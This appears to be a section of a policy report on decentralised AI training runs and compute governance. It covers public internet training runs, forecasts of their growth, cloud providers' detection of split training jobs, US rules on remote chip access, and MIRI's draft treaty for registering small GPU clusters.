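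Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute, because most of the machines only have to generate attempts at problems and send them back. Prime Intellect did this for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which further trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 nodes took part, and generating the attempts used about four times as much computation as updating the model.

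### The cost of adding sites

Some of the loss is idle time. Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes and then communicated for 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. They assume links of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But their compression settings imply that in a full round of 20 participants, each uploaded about 2 gigabytes and downloaded about 37, which would take more than ten minutes at those speeds. The limits may apply to each of a participant's eight chips, in which case the connections were much faster than the paper suggests.

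Training across separate sites also produces a worse model from the same amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as one data centre to produce an equally good model. Epoch calls this a naive extrapolation, and nobody has published a run with anywhere near that many sites. *SPICE* (2026) reports that the loss in performance grows less when each machine exchanges fewer numbers with more of its peers.

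The inefficiency of training over the internet helps regulators slightly. Legal thresholds are set in total operations, so a developer who wastes operations reaches the threshold with a weaker model. Epoch estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP across 10,000 sites would produce a model only as good as one trained with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in a single data centre.

### The public runs

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, finished in 2024, was the first decentralised training run of a model with 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes contributions from 30 independent providers, including companies and individual supporters. At most 14 nodes took part at once, with a total of 112 H100s across five countries. Each node trained alone for about 38 minutes before the nodes spent one to seven minutes combining their results.

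| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (6 × parameters × tokens) | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 30 approved providers |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | At least 70 participants, open to anyone with the hardware |
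| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 contributor nodes, open to anyone |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 48 single chips in five US data centres |

Consilience 40B, from the start-up Nous Research, used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but produced a worse model. Lidin and colleagues tested both on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve. Nous ended that phase of the project with a promise, in *The Next Phase of Psyche*, to move "from provability to performance". A regulator who ranked these two models by computation would have put the weaker one first, so computation is an unreliable guide to what an experimental run has produced.

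Covenant-72B did much better, scoring 67.1% on the same test. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%, although it was trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, and the models had different training data, so the results don't isolate the effect of the training method. Llama 2 was also not a recent model. *ImportAI 449* (2026) judged that users would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit dated in 2026.

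Anyone could join the Covenant run without approval, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips. On average, only 16.9 participants contributed to each round, or about 135 chips if each brought the minimum. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, and concludes that almost nobody could take part. The point is reasonable, although Cruz is promoting a rival system. At that price, running 17 such participants would cost about $20,000 a day.

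Pluralis-8B came closer to public participation. Most of its 330 contributor nodes were consumer graphics cards on internet connections, and over 40 days Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised H100 cluster, and the model's training error stayed close to that of a centralised reference run. An earlier run by Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer-grade cards for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. (Proposals to restrict hardware of this kind come up in a later section.)

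No finished internet run from the second half of 2026 appears to have used more computation than Covenant-72B. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developer stopped training after about two days because of the cost. By then it had processed only a thousandth as many tokens as Covenant-72B. The developer had also rented all the chips itself rather than using chips from independent owners. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a far larger model on Subnet 3 of Bittensor, the blockchain network that had coordinated Covenant-72B. The subnet's later published model, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic I*, has 10 billion parameters.

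The people behind the Covenant run had left Bittensor by then. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Covenant AI's founder accuses a Bittensor co-founder of asserting his authority over the subnet to regain control. This is only one side of the dispute, but it shows that large decentralised runs can depend on a few people staying on good terms.

A single donor can still provide more computing power than these networks have pooled. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run on computing power donated by the foundation of Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters on each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. That would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or five times the Covenant total.

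### Epoch AI's forecast

At the end of December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs about 1,000 times behind the largest conventional ones. The decentralised runs had grown by a factor of 600,000 since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier training was growing about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year:

years to catch up = log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5.0

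Epoch estimates five and a half years, which would fit a roughly 2,000-fold gap. Either way, decentralised training would catch up with frontier training between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031, and only if it kept growing extraordinarily fast until then.

Epoch thinks the obstacle to decentralised training will be a shortage of available machines, and is optimistic that engineers can cope with slow connections. It counts about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world, and the largest single site holds less than 2% of them. But a decentralised project can use only the machines that owners are willing to lend or rent out, and the biggest AI companies have little reason to join because they can afford their own data centres, which are more efficient.

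Epoch uses two earlier projects to judge how large a network might become. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. A network of that size could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the runs for GPT-4's generation of models. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would have been at the frontier when Epoch wrote.

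Epoch infers from these cases that decentralised runs could grow by a further factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at the current rate of 20 times a year, growth by a factor of 50 takes 1.3 years and growth by a factor of 5,000 takes 2.8. Three to six years matches growth of 4 times a year, which is the rate at which the gap closes. If growth lasts at most 2.8 years, even a network on the scale of Bitcoin would reach its limit while still about 20 times behind the frontier, so Epoch's figures support its conclusion more strongly than it claims.

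The runs of 2026 also give no sign that decentralised training is about to catch up with the frontier. Growth of 20 times in a year from Consilience 40B would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest run to finish, used only 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience. If frontier training grew fivefold over the same year, the gap roughly tripled. One disappointing year doesn't prove that the trend is over, since a single well-funded project could produce a much larger run.

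For regulation, how close these runs come to a fixed compute threshold may matter more than how far they are behind the frontier. Training Covenant-72B used nearly half the computation that Miotti's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow. A run on the scale of Folding@home would exceed the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and Epoch concludes that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centres.

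### What would have revealed these runs

An official could have found any of these runs by reading about it online. INTELLECT-1 had a public dashboard, and its developers named their method, hardware and sponsors. *INTELLECT-2* credits its contributors by name or online handle. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* points readers to a live dashboard and to a public blockchain that records the network's transactions. The Covenant team posted updates during training in Templar's *checkpoint one*, and Epoch AI was discussing the run in December 2025, about ten weeks before the finished model came out.

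The developers were open about these runs because they needed strangers to contribute machines, and several were also trying to prove that the method worked. The public runs show what is feasible, but they can't show how many secret runs exist, because a group whose members already had enough chips and trusted one another would have no need to advertise.

Even open networks rely on intermediaries that keep records. The INTELLECT-1 machines connected through a private network run by Tailscale and reported to a central store every two seconds. Covenant's participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare's storage service, and Pluralis used a single gatekeeper program to admit new machines. These services could help an investigator who already suspected a run. Searching everyone's internet traffic would be much less precise. The compression settings for Covenant-72B imply that each participant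 downloaded about 2.5 terabytes a day, which would stand out on a home connection but might look ordinary at a data centre. Rental bills and chip purchases would probably be better evidence than traffic.

Monitoring open recruitment would be cheap and would catch projects like these early. But recruitment takes place in forums, chat groups and research papers, so monitoring it means watching speech and association. Officials would collect the names of people who had asked how to join, answered technical questions or lent a graphics card for an afternoon. Many contributors use pseudonyms, and officials would have to demand records from chat services, payment companies or internet providers to identify them.

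Such a list would also be, in part, a list of people who distrust concentrated power over AI. The Covenant founder told The Block that his team acted on a conviction that no single entity should control AI training, and Nous promotes openly available models as a mission. A government hostile to that view could use the list for other purposes. So far, the list would have included no one training above the EU's systemic-risk threshold or California's, because none of these runs came close to either.

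### Whether thresholds can survive

Before most of these results, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that training across many sites could defeat rules based on compute thresholds. If cloud companies had to check the identity of anyone renting enough capacity for a large run, evaders would know how much they could use at each facility without a check. (The next section covers whether cloud companies could detect a job split between them.) He also thought thresholds would become outdated as algorithms improved. If governments tried to control development anyway, he expected something like the war on drugs, with much of the work moving out of sight.

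Ball used "decentralized training" to mean any run spread across several data centres, even if one company owns them all. He thought frontier models were unlikely to be trained on a network of home computers, and he did not know whether a run could span data centres with different owners or combine different kinds of chip.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* reached a less alarming conclusion. Compute-governance researchers Heim and Pilz told the news site that only around a dozen companies owned data centres with enough computing power to train frontier models, even using several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already knew who rented large amounts of computing power. A secret network of large sites would also need huge amounts of new fibre-optic cable, which would be conspicuous to lay. But the article added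 "yet" to its headline because reinforcement learning needs less communication and might remove some of these clues.

Later runs have resolved the technical questions Ball raised. Covenant-72B combined machines from dozens of owners, and Pluralis found in smaller experiments that training could tolerate up to tenfold differences in computing power between machines. But these runs have not yet led to the evasion he feared, and none has come near the 10^26 FLOP thresholds he was writing about.

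Transformer has therefore been right about the frontier, and Epoch's forecast supports its view, but its argument is less reassuring for smaller models. The Covenant participants needed no new cables or giant buildings, and *INTELLECT-2* showed that computers with different owners can share reinforcement learning over the internet. Heim and Pilz's short list of companies would not have included the people who trained either model. Miotti proposes lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP or below, and better algorithms might eventually require it. A government that did so could no longer rely on that list, and Ball's objection would become much harder to answer.

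## Cloud providers and split training jobs

Dean Ball worries that a developer could rent a little computing power from each of several companies. Banking has a close parallel. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks have long had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Somebody with $45,000 to hide could make five deposits of $9,000, each too small to report. Bankers call this structuring, and American law treats it as a crime even if the money was honestly earned. Banks also have to file a suspicious activity report when a customer's payments seem designed to stay under the limit, and they may not tell the customer. Unlike the cash report, which follows a fixed rule, this one depends on someone noticing a pattern.

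*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies the comparison to AI and describes three kinds of compute structuring. A developer might train a model in stages, with each job starting from the partly trained model the last one produced. The developer might also split the training across several accounts that run at the same time and exchange updates, or disguise it as something else, such as weather forecasting or a chatbot service.

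California's SB 53 counts a model's total computation, so splitting a training run into several jobs does not necessarily put it outside the law. But the developer calculates that total, and a cloud company that sees only one of the jobs has no reason to question it.

### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries for AI regulation by keeping records, checking customers' claims and enforcing rules. It argues that the companies can tell what type of job a customer is running, and how much computation it uses, mostly from information they already have. Seferis and Fist build on the paper's account of what the companies record.

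| Level | Examples | Do cloud companies collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses, times of access | Yes |
| Order | Number and type of chips, length of rental | Yes, to reserve the machines |
| Cluster | Traffic between servers, data entering and leaving, electricity used | Yes, to monitor the equipment |
| Chip | How busy the processor and its memory are | Some do |
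| Contents | Code, training data, settings | No, because it would violate the customer's privacy |

A cloud provider can estimate a customer's computation fairly well from the rental order alone. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at half their rated speed performs about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Network traffic helps show what kind of work it was. Chips that are training a model exchange a lot of data with one another but normally very little with the outside world, whereas a chatbot service constantly receives questions and returns answers.

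The company cannot tell from these records what the finished model will be able to do, or whether it is a language model or a tool for studying proteins. It also cannot tell whether Tuesday's job continues Monday's, or whether two customers are secretly working for the same person. It cannot even be sure whether a job is training or other work. Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have published records of jobs on their machines for researchers to classify, but Seferis and Fist concede that these are not representative of frontier training.

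### The proposed detector

The method has two stages. In the first, a cloud company asks the customer whether a job is training. If the customer does not say it is, the company checks the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between its servers against preset limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, a job that exceeds only one or two counts as potentially training, and a job that exceeds none is cleared.

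The limit on total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, or the pieces of a split run would go unnoticed. For a law that applies at 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest recording jobs of 10^24 FLOP or more, which would catch a run split into as many as 100 equal pieces.

The second stage checks all of a customer's recorded jobs for any that might be parts of the same training run. It adds up jobs that follow one another, simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, and combinations of both. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, an inspector examines the customer more closely.

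The speed limit relies on developers wanting to finish training quickly. Frontier training runs typically last about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume that nobody would accept more than about 18 months. They would set the limit so low that a run under it would take at least three or four years. By then the model would be far behind the frontier, so they regard a run that slow as "effectively safe". This is reasonable if the aim is to stop someone from getting ahead of everyone else, but less reassuring if the aim is to keep people from getting a model with a particular dangerous ability, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if it is finished three years later.

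For this to work, cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and share records of large jobs with one another or with a central regulator. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies worldwide can run frontier training. They acknowledge that the sharing is only partly in place, and that the main difficulty is political because the United States, the European Union and China would all have to cooperate.

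### Does it work?

Nobody has tested the method. The paper's "demonstration" consists of arguments about each kind of evasion, without an experiment, simulated customers or an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

The argument about staged runs is mostly convincing. If the records all carry the same customer's name, the total compute is the same whether that customer used one job or twenty. A monitor that counted only the FLOP within each job would miss the run. But adding up a customer's jobs depends on reliably checking the customer's identity. Banks have the same problem with smurfing, in which people recruit friends to make deposits for them.

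Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can disguise a training job by adding fake activity but cannot remove the real computation that training requires. A job big enough to train a frontier model will therefore exceed the limits however it is disguised. This is true, but only because the detector largely ignores what a job looks like. A genuine weather forecast of the same size would also exceed the limits, and the inspector would have to tell the two apart afterwards.

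Simultaneous jobs are the hardest case. Seferis and Fist argue that even if developers cut the traffic between sites by a factor of 1,000 or more, the remainder would be large and its regular timing would make it detectable. In the DeepSeek-V3 example from the previous section, each site would send about 630,000 terabytes over the whole run if the sites exchanged data after every update. If a run of that size could reduce its traffic as much as Covenant-72B did, by a factor of about 4,400, each site would still send about 140 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes a day over 100 days. A cloud company could easily measure this, but many lawful customers might send as much, and a regulator who set the limit low enough to catch such a run would also catch some of them.

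The paper came out in March 2026, but its account of decentralised training relies on experiments from 2024, which used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. It gives their small scale as a reason to doubt that the approach would work for large models. Covenant-72B has since weakened that argument, although it was also far from the frontier.

Seferis and Fist say their method would miss a training run whose parts need almost no contact with one another. Some researchers have trained sections of a model separately and combined them at the end, though only far below frontier scale. If this became practical, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need chips that can prove what they have computed. They also warn that removing the safety training from a model with published parameters takes so little computation that somebody could do it without coming near any threshold.

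The sharing scheme is also weak because it assumes that fewer than ten companies matter. That may be true of companies that could run a whole frontier job, but a developer can split a run among companies that can each handle only a piece. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half their peak speed performs 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. The scheme would have to include every company in every country that rents out clusters of roughly that size, and it would still not cover developers who own their chips.

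The method is therefore best suited to catching a customer who rents under one name from large companies that share records. That customer would be a careless evader or a legitimate company tempted to avoid some paperwork. The paper shows that a well-funded group with several identities would probably leave evidence too, but not that anyone could distinguish that evidence from other customers' records.

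### Customer checks in American law

No American law requires cloud companies to pool records in this way, and they have no general duty to check who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended such a duty, using a name borrowed from banking, and Microsoft had already suggested something similar. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, wanted to build on the customer checks in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. They saw an advantage in renting chips over selling them, because a cloud company can restrict access to machines it still holds, while a government has no direct control over who gets a chip after its first export.

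In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report foreigners who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June 2026 that cloud companies still had no binding obligation to verify customers or share information about them with the government. It said the companies probably knew something about their largest customers, but described this as "informal awareness".

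Congress has concentrated on China. American export rules (covered in a later section) restrict the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had still not passed it in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

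The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that if BIS used its new power, cloud companies would have to verify that buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. It also presents the argument that leaving rentals alone would let American cloud companies keep their market share and let Washington keep some view of what Chinese technology companies are doing. Customers who expect a check may move to a provider that America cannot observe.

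Without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued an interim rule that came into force on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or some twenty other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this amount equals about 750 H100s. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about ten months to reach 10^25 FLOP.

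The rule also introduces customer checks indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including their direct and indirect owners. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that exporters must also consider whether a permitted customer is training a model for a restricted one. The law firm questions whether BIS has the authority for all of this, because the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export and had supported the Act to change that.

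The interim rule partly addresses split jobs by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share their work as a unified whole. But it does not combine rentals from unconnected companies, as Seferis and Fist's shared records were meant to do. It also counts capacity whether or not the customer is training anything, with an exception for systems that only recommend products or content. The rule would not make it easier to find an American start-up that secretly trained a dangerous model on American machines.

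### Whose records, and how many

A sharing scheme would record the size and timing of every sufficiently large job, with an identifier for the customer who ran it. Seferis and Fist suggest using codes instead of legal names, but the codes would have to match across companies for anyone to connect the jobs, and somebody would have to keep the key. They do not say who could search the shared records, how long the records would last, or whether an inspector would need a court order.

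Whether cloud companies share their records with a regulator or with one another matters a great deal. Google, for example, both rents out computing power and develops frontier models. If cloud companies could see one another's records, they might work out when a rival was training a new model and how large it was, even if the records included no names. A regulator has no such commercial interest, but it would have powers that a company lacks.

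Seferis and Fist consider false alarms manageable because few companies can pay for frontier training. But the number of false alarms depends heavily on the legal threshold. Suppose regulators set the speed limit so that a run at the threshold would take at least three years, and count each chip at its full rated speed. One H100 can perform about 9.4 × 10^22 operations in three years, so dividing the threshold by that number gives the number of rented H100s that would trigger an inspection immediately. Dividing Epoch AI's count of 15.7 million H100-equivalents by that rental size gives an upper limit on how many such rentals could exist at once.

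| Legal threshold | Rental that triggers an inspection | Most such rentals in the world |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 1,070 H100s | About 15,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 107 H100s | About 150,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 11 H100s | About 1.5 million |

The true numbers would be far lower, because a few companies hold many of these chips in much larger blocks and use them for their own work. Even so, each tenfold cut in the threshold could bring in up to ten times as many customers, nearly all of the added ones smaller businesses, hospitals and university laboratories. Customers with smaller rentals would be flagged more slowly, but a university that ran enough unrelated projects would still eventually reach the limit, because the method adds up successive jobs even without evidence that they are connected. Regulators could avoid some of this by counting only the past 18 months.

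An honest company that was flagged might only have to show an inspector what it was working on, which is mild compared with the police searches of homes that electricity use has led to (described in a later section). But banks face penalties for missing a suspicious customer, so they have good reason to report too many, and they sometimes close the accounts of customers who seem more trouble than they are worth. Cloud companies under the same pressure might turn away a small foreign laboratory that couldn't document its ownership.

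Such a pool would give a future authoritarian government much less power than Bostrom's freedom tags. It would contain no conversations and, at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, data on very few private individuals. The greater danger is the enforcement role that Heim and colleagues give to cloud companies. A government that can order them to cut off a customer for illegal training could also order them to cut off a newspaper or an opposition party, and it could use the identity checks to find which accounts to close.

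## A draft treaty to register clusters above 16 chips

Developers who own their chips do not appear in any cloud company's records. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, published a draft treaty that would cover these developers. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 H100s would have to register them and accept monitoring.

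*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with 15 articles modelled on arms-control agreements. Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They expect companies to build one before anybody knows how to make it safe, and they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. They admit that the United States and China, which would run the scheme together, are not yet worried enough to sign.

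### Limits on training and on hardware

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the same ceiling Miotti proposed in 2023. Developers could still use existing models, but further training could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission.

For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would first have to show all its code and training data to a new international agency. Inspectors from the United States and China would visit the site, and the run could begin only if both approved it in writing. They would also check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Because the data might include medical records or trade secrets, the inspectors could not take any of it away. The agency could later ask for a copy of the model, and could pause the run if the model's abilities looked dangerous.

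MIRI chose the limit on clusters so that a banned run on unregistered chips would take impractically long. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s perform

16 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second

Sixteen chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume 50% of the rated speed and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, so their figures are 7.3 days and two years. They call the longer run "somewhat impractical". Two years is too long for a company that has to keep up with its rivals, but someone might be willing to wait if a treaty had stopped those rivals.

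Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are. A university or small firm might have to move its chips to another organisation's building and use them remotely, but it would still own them. Each government would give the agency the chips' locations and serial numbers, update the list every 90 days and ask for approval before anyone moved a chip. Monitoring could include cameras, resident inspectors and devices that let a council of the two powers switch chips off remotely.

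### Finding the chips that already exist

A register of new sales would miss chips people had already bought, so the treaty requires a search for them. Scher and colleagues rate eleven search methods by the size of cluster each could find. The table lists the methods they consider very useful to a government searching its own territory.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, on MIRI's assumptions | When MIRI expects registration | Very useful search methods |
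|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
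| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

On this schedule, the authorities would find clusters of each size at about the time those clusters could first complete a banned run. But the treaty requires governments to register every covered cluster within 120 days, and MIRI expects the smallest ones to take two years.

The table also shows how the search would change for smaller owners. Satellites can find large buildings, but for clusters of a hundred chips or fewer, the authorities would depend much more on owners who report themselves and on undercover officers who pretend to buy or sell chips. They would also watch repair shops, where broken chips might come back into use. Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 6,250 clusters of 16.

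Each government would also have to convince the others that it was not hiding a project of its own. Foreign inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council, which would include the United States and China, would have to approve each demand unanimously, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Other governments would then have to rely on their intelligence services, which already have a large role under the treaty.

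Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips now, before any treaty exists, and to be monitoring the location of domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents by the time the agreement takes effect. This creates a risk of turnkey totalitarianism even if negotiations fail, because a government could build the tracking system, never sign, and so avoid any limits the treaty might have placed on the system's use.

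### What unregistered chips could do

The treaty forbids owners from linking small clusters for a shared job, but that rule is useful only if somebody can detect the link. In principle, a developer could use the low-communication methods from the public internet runs to train a large model on many clusters, each too small to require registration. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate what this would cost. Rahman also works at MIRI, so the paper is partly an attempt to find weaknesses in his colleagues' plan.

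The simulation starts with the total computation the machines could perform and subtracts what they would waste by training at separate sites over ordinary internet connections. It then subtracts more for model quality, because a small site can hold only a small model, and a small model trained on an enormous amount of data performs worse than a larger model trained with the same computation.

| Threshold | Cost of the hardware | Equivalent computation after the quality deduction | Threshold compared with Covenant-72B |
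|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's ban | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 times larger |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU's systemic-risk line | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 21 times larger |
| 10^26 FLOP, California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 208 times larger |

The $1.6 million estimate is fairly close to what has already been done, since Covenant-72B is the largest finished training run over the internet, but the $3.8 billion estimate is highly speculative. Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments on models of up to 16 billion parameters, with at most 16 copies training in parallel. He then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. With more cautious assumptions about one of the techniques, the quality-adjusted total for a network of 2,000 sites falls by about half. He is confident that such a network could cross the legal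 thresholds, but says his exact values are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

The most expensive case looks less alarming after the quality deduction, because $3.8 billion would buy a model about as good as one trained in a single data centre with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took. The costs exclude staff, buildings and electricity. Rahman assumes that the developer has unlimited good training data, that the machines all finish each step together, and that the developer goes undetected for up to two years, though he says that six-month runs would cross the thresholds too.

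The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth doing. A developer who trains for too long will lose to a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

At present the longest useful run is about four and a half months. Rahman expects that under the treaty hardware would improve by 6% a year and software by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%. As continuous rates these total about 0.49, so the longest useful run would be roughly 1 ÷ 0.49, or two years. A successful treaty would therefore give evaders more time. Rahman chose the 50% figure after corresponding with the treaty's drafters, even though the treaty is supposed to stop software progress altogether.

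### Six ways to catch an evader

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden people who are not training anything illegal. The last column below, which is not part of his ratings, lists the people each measure would affect most directly.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? | People affected |
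|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes | Owners of AI chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes | Workers, suppliers and anyone they accuse |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Owners of small clusters |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes | Occupants of suspected sites |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | No | Every internet subscriber |
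| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No | Every internet subscriber |

These one-word judgements are by Rahman, a MIRI researcher, and concern how to enforce MIRI's treaty. He gives reasons for them but reports no tests of the measures and no ratings from outsiders.

He favours a chip registry because an evader would struggle to find enough chips if most were on record. Scattered machines waste computation, so an evader needs more chips than an ordinary developer. The rating assumes that the chips can also report their locations (a later section explains how). Existing chips cannot do this, and many never will, so the high rating applies to a future system that would be incomplete until today's chips wear out. A paper register could begin sooner, but the table has no separate rating for one.

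Whistleblower programmes could start immediately. A developer with hundreds of small sites needs people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them might report the developer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their evidence, and its programme has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman says the Senate has passed, would also reward people who report illegal chip exports. He proposes a similar scheme for illegal training runs.

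Scher and colleagues are more cautious about paying informants, which they mention only as an option because it may look like bribing people to betray their countries. Their treaty would protect informants from retaliation, cancel any contract that forbade them to speak, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues consider informants very useful for international checks on clusters of 16 chips or more, whereas Rahman considers them of little use against states, since one country's programme cannot easily reach people inside another's secret project.

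Calling the burden "very low" seems too generous, though it may be right for companies that nobody reports. Rewards also attract mistaken and malicious reports, and an innocent person might have to let the police examine their computers. A government that already pays people to inform on dissidents would have another reason to do so. Informants are also least likely to help in the cheapest case, at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because the simulated operation is so small that a few people who trusted one another could run it without hiring anybody.

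Rahman's amendment to the treaty would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the total in 16 H100s. The original limit applied only to speed, but some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster just under that limit could hold a surprisingly large model. With the memory limit, evaders would have to train smaller models or divide one model between sites, and either choice wastes computation.

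MIRI's blog post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) announced that this change closed the loophole. It estimated that training a frontier-scale model in secret would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites. The paper that followed in May keeps the fivefold increase in sites but puts the extra cost at about 50%, for a model of 10^25 FLOP, and says that evasion would remain possible. At the other two thresholds, 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the limit may add nothing, because the cheapest hardware in Rahman's results already complies with it.

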